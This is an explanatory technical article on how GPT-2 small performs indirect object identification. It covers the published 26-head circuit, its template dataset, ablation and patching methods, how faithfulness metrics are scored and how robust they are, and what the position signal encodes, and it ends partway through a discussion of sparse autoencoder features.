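# The indirect-object-identification circuit in GPT-2 small on reworded, adversarial and natural sentences

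## The task, the circuit and the sentences it was found on

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the missing name is "Mary". GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, nearly always favours "Mary" over "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model does this and identified 26 attention heads, components of the model that together produce most of this behaviour. Researchers call such a set a circuit, meaning a part of the network's computation that accounts for one behaviour. The task has since become a standard example in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through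 its internal parts.

Wang and colleagues found and tested their circuit on sentences generated by a program from 15 fixed frames. Most sentences people write look nothing like those frames, and the model may well process them differently. Only experiments can show whether the circuit's 26 heads still describe GPT-2 small on reworded, adversarial and natural sentences, and the answer depends a good deal on what the circuit is and which sentences it was found on.

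### GPT-2 small on one sentence

The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Mary and John sentence has 14 tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. The four positions that matter are "Mary", the indirect object (IO), at token 2; "John", the subject (S), at tokens 4 (S1) and 10 (S2); and the final "to" (END), where the model has to predict what comes next.

The model keeps a list of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the sentence. The list starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each of the 12 layers adds to it. Each layer has 12 attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. The whole model has 144 heads, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives its size as 124 million parameters.

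At each position, an attention head computes a query and compares it with the keys from that position and every earlier one. It converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, then adds the weighted sum of the values from those positions to the residual stream at the current position. Where a head attends and what it copies from there are separate properties, and the circuit depends on both.

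At END the model turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for a widely used software library, shows the result for a close variant in which John gives "a bottle of milk". "Mary" gets a probability of 70.1% (logit 18.09), "the" 4.7%, "John" 4.5% (logit 15.35) and "them" 4.1%.

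The logit difference is the correct name's score minus the other name's, so it is positive when the model prefers the correct name. Here it is 2.74, which makes "Mary" about 15 times as likely as "John". TransformerLens gives two reasons for measuring the task this way. Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability, and subtraction cancels any such constant. The difference also isolates the choice between the two names from other choices the model must make at that point, such as whether a name, a pronoun or an article should come next. A large logit difference therefore doesn't show that the model would output a name.

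### What the 26 heads do

"John" is the wrong answer because it has already occurred twice, but this repetition is hard to detect from the end of the sentence. TransformerLens points out that a head at END that puts a weight of 0.3 on each "John" gets the same result as a head that puts 0.6 on a single "John". The repetition is much easier to detect at the second "John", where the model only has to check whether the current token has appeared before, and the published circuit detects it there by two routes.

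The short route uses Duplicate Token heads. At S2, these heads attend back to S1 and write a signal into the residual stream indicating that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.

The longer route has two stages. Previous Token heads attend from each token to the one before it, so at "went" they record that the previous token was "John". Induction heads at S2 then attend to "went", because the token before it matches the current one. In other text, induction heads help the model continue repeated sequences by raising the score of "B" after "A B ... A". Here their output serves as another pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues say they did not investigate how the heads produce this pointer.

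S-Inhibition heads at END attend mostly to S2, with an average weight of 0.51. They copy to END the subject's name and first position, which earlier heads wrote at S2. The next group of heads uses this information to form its queries, which lowers its attention to "John".

The next group, the Name Mover heads, attend from END to earlier names and copy whatever name they attend to into the output. With "John" suppressed, most of their attention falls on "Mary"; the average weight on the IO is 0.59. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues computed what each would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. For all three heads, that name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

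Two Negative Name Movers work like Name Movers with the sign reversed, lowering the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging helps the model avoid high loss when it is wrong. When they knocked out the three Name Movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They labelled eight heads Backup Name Movers. The choice was partly arbitrary, since it took the heads outside the other classes whose effect after the knockout passed a threshold of 2%. Only four of the eight closely resemble Name Movers. Of the others, two attend equally to both names, one favours S1, and one attends to S2 and writes against it.

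| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after S1 | S1 |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | the token after S1 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies by head |

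In each head's label, the first number is the layer and the second is the head within that layer, both counted from zero. The circuit includes each head only at its stated position, so its 26 heads, out of 144 in the model, account for about 1.1% of all pairs of head and position.

There is some evidence that the early heads do these jobs outside the template sentences. Wang and colleagues ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 fit their roles less clearly, and the paper labels them "fuzzy". In this test, 0.10 did not act as a duplicate detector at all. The results support the roles assigned to individual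 heads, but random tokens are very different from English prose, and the test does not show whether the heads work together as a circuit on other sentences.

The circuit also contains no MLPs. Wang and colleagues left them all running, but they matter to the task. Knocking out the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference, and knocking out all the later ones together lowers it to −1.1. The published circuit describes how information about names moves between positions, and leaves the processing at each position as it is.

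### The three-step algorithm

Wang and colleagues summarise the circuit's function as a procedure that a person could carry out by hand:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Step 2 corresponds to the Name Movers attending less to "John"; no head deletes the name. More important for other sentences, the procedure ignores grammar. It rules out a name only for being a duplicate, regardless of who gives, who receives or what the verb is. Elsewhere, the same paper describes the rule differently, as predicting whichever name isn't the subject of the last clause. The two rules give the same answer on every sentence used to find the circuit, so those sentences cannot show which rule the model follows. When both names occur twice, the first rule excludes both, while the second still picks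 one.

### Fifteen templates and a hundred names

A template is a sentence frame with slots for two names and, usually, a place and an object. The paper's 15 templates are similar. In all of them the two names first appear joined by "and", and six begin with "Then,". At the end of seven, the subject "gave a" something "to" the other person, and six more use a variation such as "decided to give it to" or "wanted to give a". The other two describe a long argument, after which one person "said to" the other. These two are exceptions to the paper's remark that the subject gives an object to the IO in all its examples.

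A filled-in template might read "While John and Mary were commuting to the store, John gave a drink to", or "Friends John and Mary found a drink at the store. John gave it to". Both have the subject first. This is the BABA order, where B is the subject and A is the indirect object. Swapping the first two names gives the ABBA order, as in the sentence about Mary and John at the top. Muhia's *mecha_ioi* (2022), an independent release of the dataset, contains both versions of each template, for a total of 30 frames.

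The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. The program drew from the lists at random, and the resulting sentences are always grammatical but sometimes odd. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) still drew its test sentences from the same templates and from lists of the same size.

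Wang and colleagues also built a second set of sentences from the same frames to supply replacement values. These ABC sentences use three different names instead of two, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". They keep the grammar but remove the repeated name that identifies the answer, so Alice and Bob are equally good answers.

### Replacing what a head writes

To test whether a head matters, researchers ablate it: they replace its output with something that carries no information about the prompt, then measure the change in the logit difference. Wang and colleagues found that replacing the output with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a head's typical output as a kind of constant, so they used average outputs instead.

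Mean ablation of head 9.9 at END in the Mary and John sentence replaces the head's output with its average output at that position over many ABC sentences from the same template. The average keeps information those sentences have in common, such as that the head is outputting a name, but averaging removes the information about which name it is.

Resample ablation takes the replacement from a single other prompt. The researcher runs the model on the sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie, saves what head 9.9 wrote at END, and inserts that into the run on Mary and John. The head now promotes Alice, Bob or both. A single swap is weak evidence, so the researcher repeats it with many prompts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many different insertions. The two methods can give different results for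 the same head. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend replacements from real prompts, partly because these tend to keep the model closer to its normal states.

The averaging required every name, place and object to be one token long, because the mean for token 5 of a template makes sense only if token 5 is the same part of the sentence each time. In the Mary and John sentence, token 5 is "went". If the first name took two tokens, token 5 would be "John", and the average would mix a verb with a name. Wang and colleagues averaged within each template for the same reason, since a given position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. The one-token limit was reasonable and convenient, but it kept longer names out of the data.

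The choice of replacement sentences matters as much as the method. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would remove information about which name is repeated but keep the information that a name is repeated, which half the circuit detects. Averaging over ABC sentences removes both. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss the alternatives for a sentence of this type. For example, changing only who gives and who receives traces the parts of the model that represent the indirect object, but misses those that only register a repeated name. They recommend changing all the names to confirm a whole circuit.

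Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output using path patching, with ABC sentences as the source. Path patching is a form of resample ablation that changes what one head sends along one route and leaves its other effects alone. They first replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits at END. Replacing the contributions of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while replacing those of 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Next they looked for heads that affect the Name Movers' queries and found the four S-Inhibition heads, then looked for heads that feed those. To test the finished circuit, they mean-ablated everything outside it, and the 26 heads kept 87% of the model's average logit difference.

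All of this evidence comes from one family of sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching results in general depend on the prompts used and do not show how the model behaves on other kinds of prompt.

### How well the model does the task

Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 template sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the indirect object (IO) over the subject (S). The model gave the IO a higher logit than S in 99.3% of the sentences, and the mean probability of the IO was 49%.

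The 99.3% figure compares only the two names and ignores every other word, while the 49% figure means that about half of the model's probability goes to other continuations, such as "the", "them" or "his", which are often good English. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses a stricter test, which treats the IO as the expected next token, and reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small. The model is therefore nearly perfect at IOI only when it is scored on the choice between the two names.

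The baseline is solid on that narrower question. With a shorter list of 16 names, 7 places and 7 objects, *From Correlation to Cause* reports a mean logit difference of 3.73 and no errors in its sample. *gpt 2 sometimes fails at ioi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports results for all of the roughly 9 million sentences that the BABA templates can produce. The model preferred the subject in 1.348% of them, or about 125,000. That rate is nearly twice the 0.7% implied by Wang and colleagues' sample, which included both name orders rather than just one.

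The logit difference also varies a lot between sentences that look alike. Across eight prompts that TransformerLens lists, the mean is 3.55, almost exactly the published figure, but single prompts range from 1.72 to 5.77. The difference is 1.72 when Sid gives Dan the apple and 5.28 when the two names are swapped in an otherwise identical sentence. This is partly because the model gives some names higher logits whatever the sentence. For example, one constant in its final layer adds about 1 to the logit of "John" relative to "Mary".

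So names, places, objects and the order of the first two names all vary in this data. Some things never do:

- One name occurs twice, and the indirect object occurs once.
- The subject is always the last name before the blank.
- The final clause is about giving or, in two templates, saying.
- There are two people, and no third name ever competes with theirs.

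## What it means for the circuit to hold

Once a researcher changes one of these fixed features, "the circuit still holds" can mean four different things:

1. Behaviour: GPT-2 small still gives the indirect object (IO) a higher logit than the subject (S).
2. Same heads: the published heads still matter in the full model.
3. Sufficiency: the published circuit, run with every other head ablated, still reproduces the model's output.
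4. Explanation: the three-step algorithm still predicts what the model does.

Each claim needs its own experiment. Running the model is enough to check behaviour. To check the same-heads claim, a researcher ablates published heads in the otherwise intact model and measures the change in the logit difference, or looks at where those heads attend. To check sufficiency, the researcher does the opposite, keeping the circuit and ablating everything else. To check the explanation, the researcher works out which name the algorithm gives and sees whether the model ranks that name higher. This last test is very easy to pass on the templates, because the algorithm always gives the IO and the model nearly always ranks it higher. A much cruder rule, such as picking the name that didn't come last, would score just as well there.

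### How the claims come apart

The behaviour can persist when the other claims fail. If some new kind of sentence switched off the Name Movers, the Backup Name Movers could keep the model choosing "Mary", and its answers would not show that different heads were producing them. The algorithm can also fail to explain the model's answers. When both names occur twice, it has no name left to output, yet the model still prefers the IO in about three quarters of the passages of this kind that Wang and colleagues tried.

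A circuit can also be sufficient without containing all the parts the model normally uses. Niels and Iván give a toy example in *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*. A task needs node A plus either B1 or B2, and B1 normally inhibits B2. A and B2 do the task perfectly when run alone, although B2 contributes nothing in the intact model. The example also shows the reverse, since A matters in the intact model but gets only half the score when run alone.

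Backups like B2 make the same-heads claim hard to test by ablating one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports how well different rankings separate backup heads from other heads in GPT-2 small on this task, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement values. The paper's own method, which accounts for joint ablations, scored at least 0.94 with all of the replacement values. A small effect from ablating a single head is therefore poor evidence that the head has no part in the task.

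Different connections can also carry out the same computation, so an explanation could still hold if the circuit changes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, a family of openly released language models. The task was to copy a token from earlier in the sequence, and they varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits looked different for rare and common tokens, but connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency group also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Because the task and models were different, this result shows only that the same is possible for IOI.

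Finally, the circuit can be sufficient even on a sentence the model gets wrong. If the model wrongly scores "John" above "Mary", and the isolated circuit does so by the same margin, the circuit has reproduced the model's behaviour. But the three-step algorithm still gives "Mary", so it is wrong as an explanation of what the model does on that sentence.

### Scores for an isolated circuit

Most of the published numbers concern sufficiency, and there are several ways to compute them. Let F(M) be the full model's mean logit difference over a set of sentences, and F(C) the mean for the circuit with everything else ablated. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap between them:

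gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

A perfect circuit has a gap of 0. People more often quote the ratio, as a fraction or a percentage:

ratio = F(C) / F(M)

The ratio gives a circuit credit for anything the model would do with no circuit at all. The usual correction subtracts the score of the empty circuit, written ∅, in which every component that the test can ablate is ablated:

normalised score = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

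Suppose the model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the empty circuit 2. The ratio of circuit to model is 75%, but the circuit restores only half of the score lost when everything is ablated, so the normalised score is 0.5. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this normalised score and also runs the reverse experiment, in which ablating only the circuit should do about as much damage as ablating everything. The correction should be small on the IOI templates, because the program draws names at random and an empty circuit should not favour the IO on average. It may be larger on other sentences.

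A circuit with a ratio above 1 is unfaithful to the model, however well it does the task. If the model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 6, the model favours "Mary" by about 55 to 1 and the circuit by about 400 to 1. Either something outside the circuit normally reduces the preference, or the ablation itself has increased it. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit on a different language task. The score moved unevenly back towards 1 as the researchers added more parts to the circuit. The published IOI circuit also goes above 1 on some sentences that repeat both names, so it will matter whether the ratio is above or below 1.

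All three scores ignore every word except the two names. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output instead. With P(t) for the probability that the model gives token t and Q(t) for the circuit's, it is

KL = Σ P(t) · ln(P(t) / Q(t))

summed over every token in the vocabulary. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Say the model gives "Mary" 60%, "John" 4% and other words 36%, while the circuit gives 30%, 2% and 68%. Both favour "Mary" by 15 to 1, so their logit differences match exactly, but the KL divergence is at least 0.21. Whether that counts against the circuit depends on the claim. A circuit meant only to choose between two names doesn't have to get the probability of "the" right. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, used this stricter measure when they searched for sentences on which circuit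 and model disagree.

The simplest comparison is whether the circuit and the model pick the same name. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compute this separately for the model's right and wrong answers:

correct agreement = share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives

error agreement = share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives

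The split is necessary because the model rarely makes mistakes on the templates. A circuit that always predicted the IO would agree with the model on more than 99% of sentences without reproducing any of its mistakes. The published circuit fails to reproduce most of them.

### Four sentences with the same average

The model and the circuit can have the same average logit difference but behave differently on individual sentences. In a made-up example with four sentences, the model has logit differences of 4, 4, 4 and −1, and the circuit has 3, 3, 3 and 2. Both average 2.75, but the model gets the last sentence wrong and the circuit gets it right. The last column gives the KL divergence as if the two names were the only words in the vocabulary.

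| Sentence | Model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1.01 |
| Mean | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

The gap is 0 and the ratio of the means is 1, both perfect scores, because the circuit's differences from the model cancel. It falls short by 1 on each of the first three sentences and overshoots by 3 on sentence 4. Correct agreement is three out of three, but error agreement is zero out of one because the circuit does not reproduce the model's only error, on sentence 4. Nearly all of the KL divergence also comes from that sentence.

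The mean of the ratios, 6%, at least shows that something is wrong, but it is erratic because a sentence's ratio becomes very large when the model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.02 and the circuit's is 2, the ratio for that sentence is 10,000%.

### Wang and colleagues' own tests

On their template sentences, Wang and colleagues found a gap of 0.46 between the circuit's mean and the model's mean of 3.56, which is where the figure of 87% comes from. This result alone doesn't single out their 26 heads, because a simpler circuit of 13 heads came closer to the model's mean, with a gap of only 0.1. The simpler circuit left out the Negative and Backup Name Movers and kept only two heads each from the Duplicate Token and Induction classes.

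Their reason for preferring the larger circuit was a criterion they call completeness. Suppose a model runs two identical mechanisms side by side, and either is enough to get the answer. A circuit containing just one of them is perfectly faithful, yet it leaves out half the story. Removing that mechanism from both the circuit and the model exposes the omission, because the circuit stops working and the model doesn't. So for a set of heads K taken from the circuit, they computed

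incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

which should be small for every possible K. There are far too many sets to try them all. The scores were small for ten random sets and for each whole class of heads, and on these tests the 13-head circuit did clearly worse. Then the researchers searched greedily, adding heads to K one at a time to make the score as large as possible. This found sets with incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the other 87% is a coincidence). Both circuits did about equally badly here. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and the paper offers no interpretation of them. They are still good evidence that the model has ways of doing the task that the published circuit doesn't include.

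The remaining criterion, minimality, checks that the circuit has no useless heads. For each head v, the researchers looked for a set K such that removing v and K together gives the circuit a different score than removing K alone. They found one for every head, with a difference of at least 1% of the original logit difference, though 1% is only about 0.04.

Niels and Iván argue that these definitions don't quite match the ordinary meanings of the terms. When K is empty, completeness is the same as faithfulness, so an unfaithful circuit automatically counts as incomplete. The completeness test also only involves removing parts, so it can't detect that adding one would help. Testing heads one at a time can also leave useless groups in the circuit. In one of their examples, node A does the whole task while two other nodes output +1 and −1. Removing either of the two ruins the result, so both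 count as necessary, but removing both changes nothing.

Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, later tested it with causal scrubbing, a harsher test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies this should make no difference. His best guess was that the published circuit is among the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many more paths matter. He had no concise way to describe those additional paths.

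### Formal hypothesis tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns similar criteria into statistical tests and applies them to six circuits. It treats a circuit as a set of edges (connections between components) and replaces the values on edges outside the circuit with values from sentences containing other names. The IOI circuit failed all three of the paper's strict tests.

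In the equivalence test, an ideal circuit should have a higher logit difference than the model on about half of the sentences, and the test accepts anything from 40% to 60%. The IOI circuit's logit difference was higher on 24% of inputs. The other three circuits that researchers had found in trained models did worse, at 3% to 10%. The test ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that was always lower by a trivial amount would fail it completely. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are still related to the full model's. They were (p = 0.01), so some information relevant to the task lies outside the circuit. That fits the greedy search, although a p-value doesn't measure how much information is left.

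In the minimality test, Shi and colleagues compared the effect of cutting each edge with the effect of cutting a randomly added edge. Some of the circuit's edges mattered no more than the random ones. The researchers could remove about 20% of the edges with little loss of faithfulness. Cutting more edges sometimes improved the score and sometimes worsened it. They link this to components that push the model away from the right answer, like the Negative Name Movers.

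The circuit did much better against a less demanding standard. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even those with 90% of the model's edges, and removing it did significantly more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size. But removing the circuit also did more harm than removing the entire model with these replacement values, though not when the researchers used zeros instead. They concluded that damage from a knockout isn't enough to judge a circuit by. Together, the tests suggest that the circuit is an important part of the model's computation on template sentences but not the complete mechanism, and they don't test the three-step algorithm.

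### How the score depends on the test

The oddity with the knockouts is one case of a general problem. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices in an ablation experiment and show that seven earlier circuit studies each combined them differently. They then vary these choices for the IOI circuit, keeping the circuit and the task fixed.

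The largest change came from ablating edges instead of nodes. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as heads with particular connections between them, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. This lets a Previous Token head in the circuit send its output straight to a Name Mover, although the circuit contains no such connection. The LessWrong post *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, which accompanies the paper of the same name, reports that the average ratio rises to nearly 150% when every connection outside the circuit is ablated. The circuit is therefore less faithful when limited to its specified connections than it was in the original test. Makou and colleagues found the same weakness on their copying task, where leaving in all the outgoing connections of each selected component inflated a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

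The score also depends on the values that replace the ablated activations. Miller and colleagues got lower scores with resample ablation than with mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated nodes. Zhang and colleagues found large differences on template sentences, where the published circuit has a normalised score of 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.644 with resample ablation and 0.906 with constants that they trained to keep the output close to the model's.

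The scores fell consistently when Miller and colleagues ignored the circuit's token positions and treated each head as a whole. They were also lower on ABBA sentences than on BABA sentences, and rose with the number of ABC sentences used for each average. The LessWrong post reports that about four ABC sentences are enough to reproduce the 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* suggests that an average over so few sentences is still biased towards particular wrong names, and that a larger set cancels out these biases. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues got a higher figure with mean ablation, although their score also subtracts the empty circuit's score.

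Even with every choice fixed, the circuit's faithfulness varies widely from sentence to sentence. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not for many individual sentences. They also found that averaging the ratios for each sentence gives a much higher result than dividing the two means. In their post, they call the first method more natural. That is hard to agree with when some sentences score above 10,000%, and the spread is more informative than either average.

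They argue more broadly that an ablation partly defines the task. A circuit tested with averages over ABC sentences only has to choose the name, while one tested with zeros also has to include the components that determine that a name belongs there. They checked this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits are known. In one of them, a connection that carries only token positions is essential under zero ablation but unnecessary under resample ablation, because the positions are the same in every input.

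### New sentences bring a new test

A changed score on new sentences may come from the test and not from the circuit. The template sentences have matching ABC sentences to average over, but a sentence from a novel does not. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that averages over ordinary web text should work about as well as zeros, and the person who replied agreed. Using such averages on natural sentences makes the test harder than the one Wang and colleagues ran. Sentences of different lengths are also hard to average position by position, and ignoring position lowers the score by itself. A set with more ABBA sentences will also tend to score lower.

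The ratio also depends on the model's confidence. If the model's mean logit difference fell from 3.56 to 1.5 on a new set of sentences, but the gap between the model and the circuit stayed at 0.46, the ratio would drop from 87% to 69%.

The best way to avoid misreading results on new sentences is to run the same test on the original templates, with the same kind of replacement values, number of replacement sentences and mix of name orders, and to report the gap and the single-sentence results alongside the ratio. Without that comparison, even a 30-point fall on new sentences would be hard to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues produced a fall of that size on the original templates just by changing the replacement values.

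## Position, sentence length and names of several tokens

Swapping the order of the names, adding words, or replacing "John" with a two-token name moves the tokens in a template sentence without changing its meaning. The published circuit depends on token positions because its S-Inhibition heads direct the Name Movers' attention away from the subject mainly by marking where the subject first appeared. Whether the circuit still works after these changes therefore depends on how those heads encode position.

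### The token signal and the position signal

The S-Inhibition heads write two signals at END. The token signal carries the subject's name, so the Name Movers attend less to "John" wherever it appears. The position signal carries the position of S1, so they attend less to that position whichever name is there. In ordinary template sentences the two signals always point to the same name, so Wang and colleagues had to make them conflict to measure each one.

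Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four S-Inhibition heads with those from a donor sentence, as in resample ablation, and let the later layers recompute. The donor had the same frame but different names in the slots. They made donors by substituting random names, swapping IO and S1, making the IO the subject of the final clause, and combining these changes. This gave six datasets, in which the position signal was either original or inverted and the token signal was original, unrelated or inverted.

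The table compares each donor with the receiving sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A 1 means the signal matches the original, −1 means it points to the other name or position, and 0 means the name is unrelated.

| Names in the donor | Position | Token | Measured logit difference | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | 1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.31 |
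| John and Mary … Mary | 1 | −1 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John | −1 | 1 | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob | −1 | 0 | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John … Mary | −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The last column comes from the formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to the measurements:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

In the third row, for example, the position signal is original and the token signal inverted, which gives 2.31 − 0.99 = 1.32.

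The position signal matters more than the token signal. Inverting the token signal alone halves the logit difference, but "Mary" still has a higher logit than "John". Inverting the position signal alone gives "John" the higher logit. With both inverted, "John" leads by almost as much as "Mary" originally did, because the Name Movers now attend to S1 and copy it.

Wang and colleagues put the formula's mean error at 7% of the original logit difference, but in every row the measured value is higher than the formula's, by 0.14 to 0.45. Adding a constant of 0.28 to the formula would cut the average error from 0.28 to about 0.10. So there may be a small preference for the IO that doesn't depend on what the S-Inhibition heads write, although the experiment can't show where it comes from.

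The position signal comes from the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. When Wang and colleagues patched in those heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition heads. Patching from sentences with a different subject in the same place produced less than 8% of that fall. The token signal must therefore reach the S-Inhibition heads some other way. The simplest route is from the name at S2, which those heads already attend to.

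If a new kind of sentence removed the position signal but kept the token signal, the formula would give a logit difference of 0.99. The model would still assign the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, but the ratio would be less than 3 to 1, compared with about 35 to 1 on the templates. This is an extrapolation, because none of the six datasets had an unrelated position signal.

### What the position signal encodes

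The position of S1 could mean at least four things. In the Mary and John sentence, S1 is token 4, six tokens before S2, the second of the two names, and the name after "and". If the first two names swap places, S1 becomes token 2, eight tokens before S2, the first of the two names, and the name before "and". Within a template, any one of these facts determines the other three.

Token counts indicate the order of the names less reliably across templates. S1 and S2 are eight tokens apart in both "After John and Mary went to the store, John", which has BABA order, and "When Mary and John got a drink at the store, John", which has ABBA order. In all 15 templates, the order of the names still corresponds to their places on either side of "and".

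Wang and colleagues expected the signal to be mostly about the distance between S1 and S2. They tested this by patching in the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from sentences with longer openings, and the logit difference went from 3.56 to 3.57. This rules out absolute token position as the signal, since every name in the donor sentences had moved. But the distance between S1 and S2 stayed the same, so the test can't separate distance from the two remaining possibilities. The receiving sentences also kept their normal length, so the test didn't run the circuit on longer ones.

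Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, treated the signal as a variable with two values: the subject is either the first or the second name in the opening clause. A variable like that could occupy a single direction in the residual stream, meaning one fixed pattern across its 768 numbers. To test a direction v, they measured how strongly it was present in two sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, then moved that amount across:

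patched state = own state + (donor's amount − own amount) × v

They did this at END after layer 8, between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers. They found one direction by calculating which change would most shift the Name Movers' attention between the two names. They trained another to have the largest effect on the model's answer, and tested it on names, objects, places and templates that they hadn't used in training.

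Their main measure was the percentage fall in the logit difference. A fall of 100% removes the average preference for the IO, and a larger fall reverses it.

| What the patch replaced | Average fall in logit difference | Sentences where the subject won |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at END after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction from the Name Movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

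One direction out of 768 therefore has about as much effect as the entire state at that point, or more. The numbers also fit the earlier experiment, in which inverting the position signal reduced the logit difference by 128%, from 3.55 to −0.99.

Makelov and colleagues wrote their paper mainly to show that a direction can change the answer without being one the model uses. They also trained a direction inside the layer 8 MLP, which has no significant part in the IOI circuit. Patching along it lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, yet patching the whole MLP raised it slightly. When they removed the part of the direction that can't influence anything later in the model, the reduction fell to 13.5%. The original patch had activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

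The trained direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Its effect stayed at 127.5% after removing the part that the Name Movers' queries can't read. It also closely resembled the direction derived from attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78 against about 0.03 for random directions. This is good evidence that the position signal takes a simple form by the time it reaches END. It doesn't show what determines the signal's value, because in every template the first name is also the one before "and".

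Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguished between those two possibilities. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers try to interpret each feature by looking at the text on which it is active. Kissane and colleagues trained autoencoders on the combined output of the attention heads in each layer of GPT-2 small. In layer 5, which contains three of the circuit's Induction heads, they removed the features one at a time at S2. Hundreds of features were active there at least once, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed.

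All three features were active on repeated tokens whose earlier copy was next to "and". Two mattered most in BABA sentences, where the first "John" comes before "and", and the other mattered most in ABBA sentences, where it comes after. The researchers found similar features in layers 3 and 6, including one in layer 3 that also responds to "or". They selected the features with the largest effects, without searching for "and".

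They then tested the idea without the autoencoders, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from altered sentences. One set of alterations replaced every name with a random one, added filler such as "It was a nice day" at the start, and put more filler between S1 and S2. The only relevant feature it preserved was whether the repeated name first came before or after "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the logit difference with those outputs set to zero. When the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside", the model kept just 43%.

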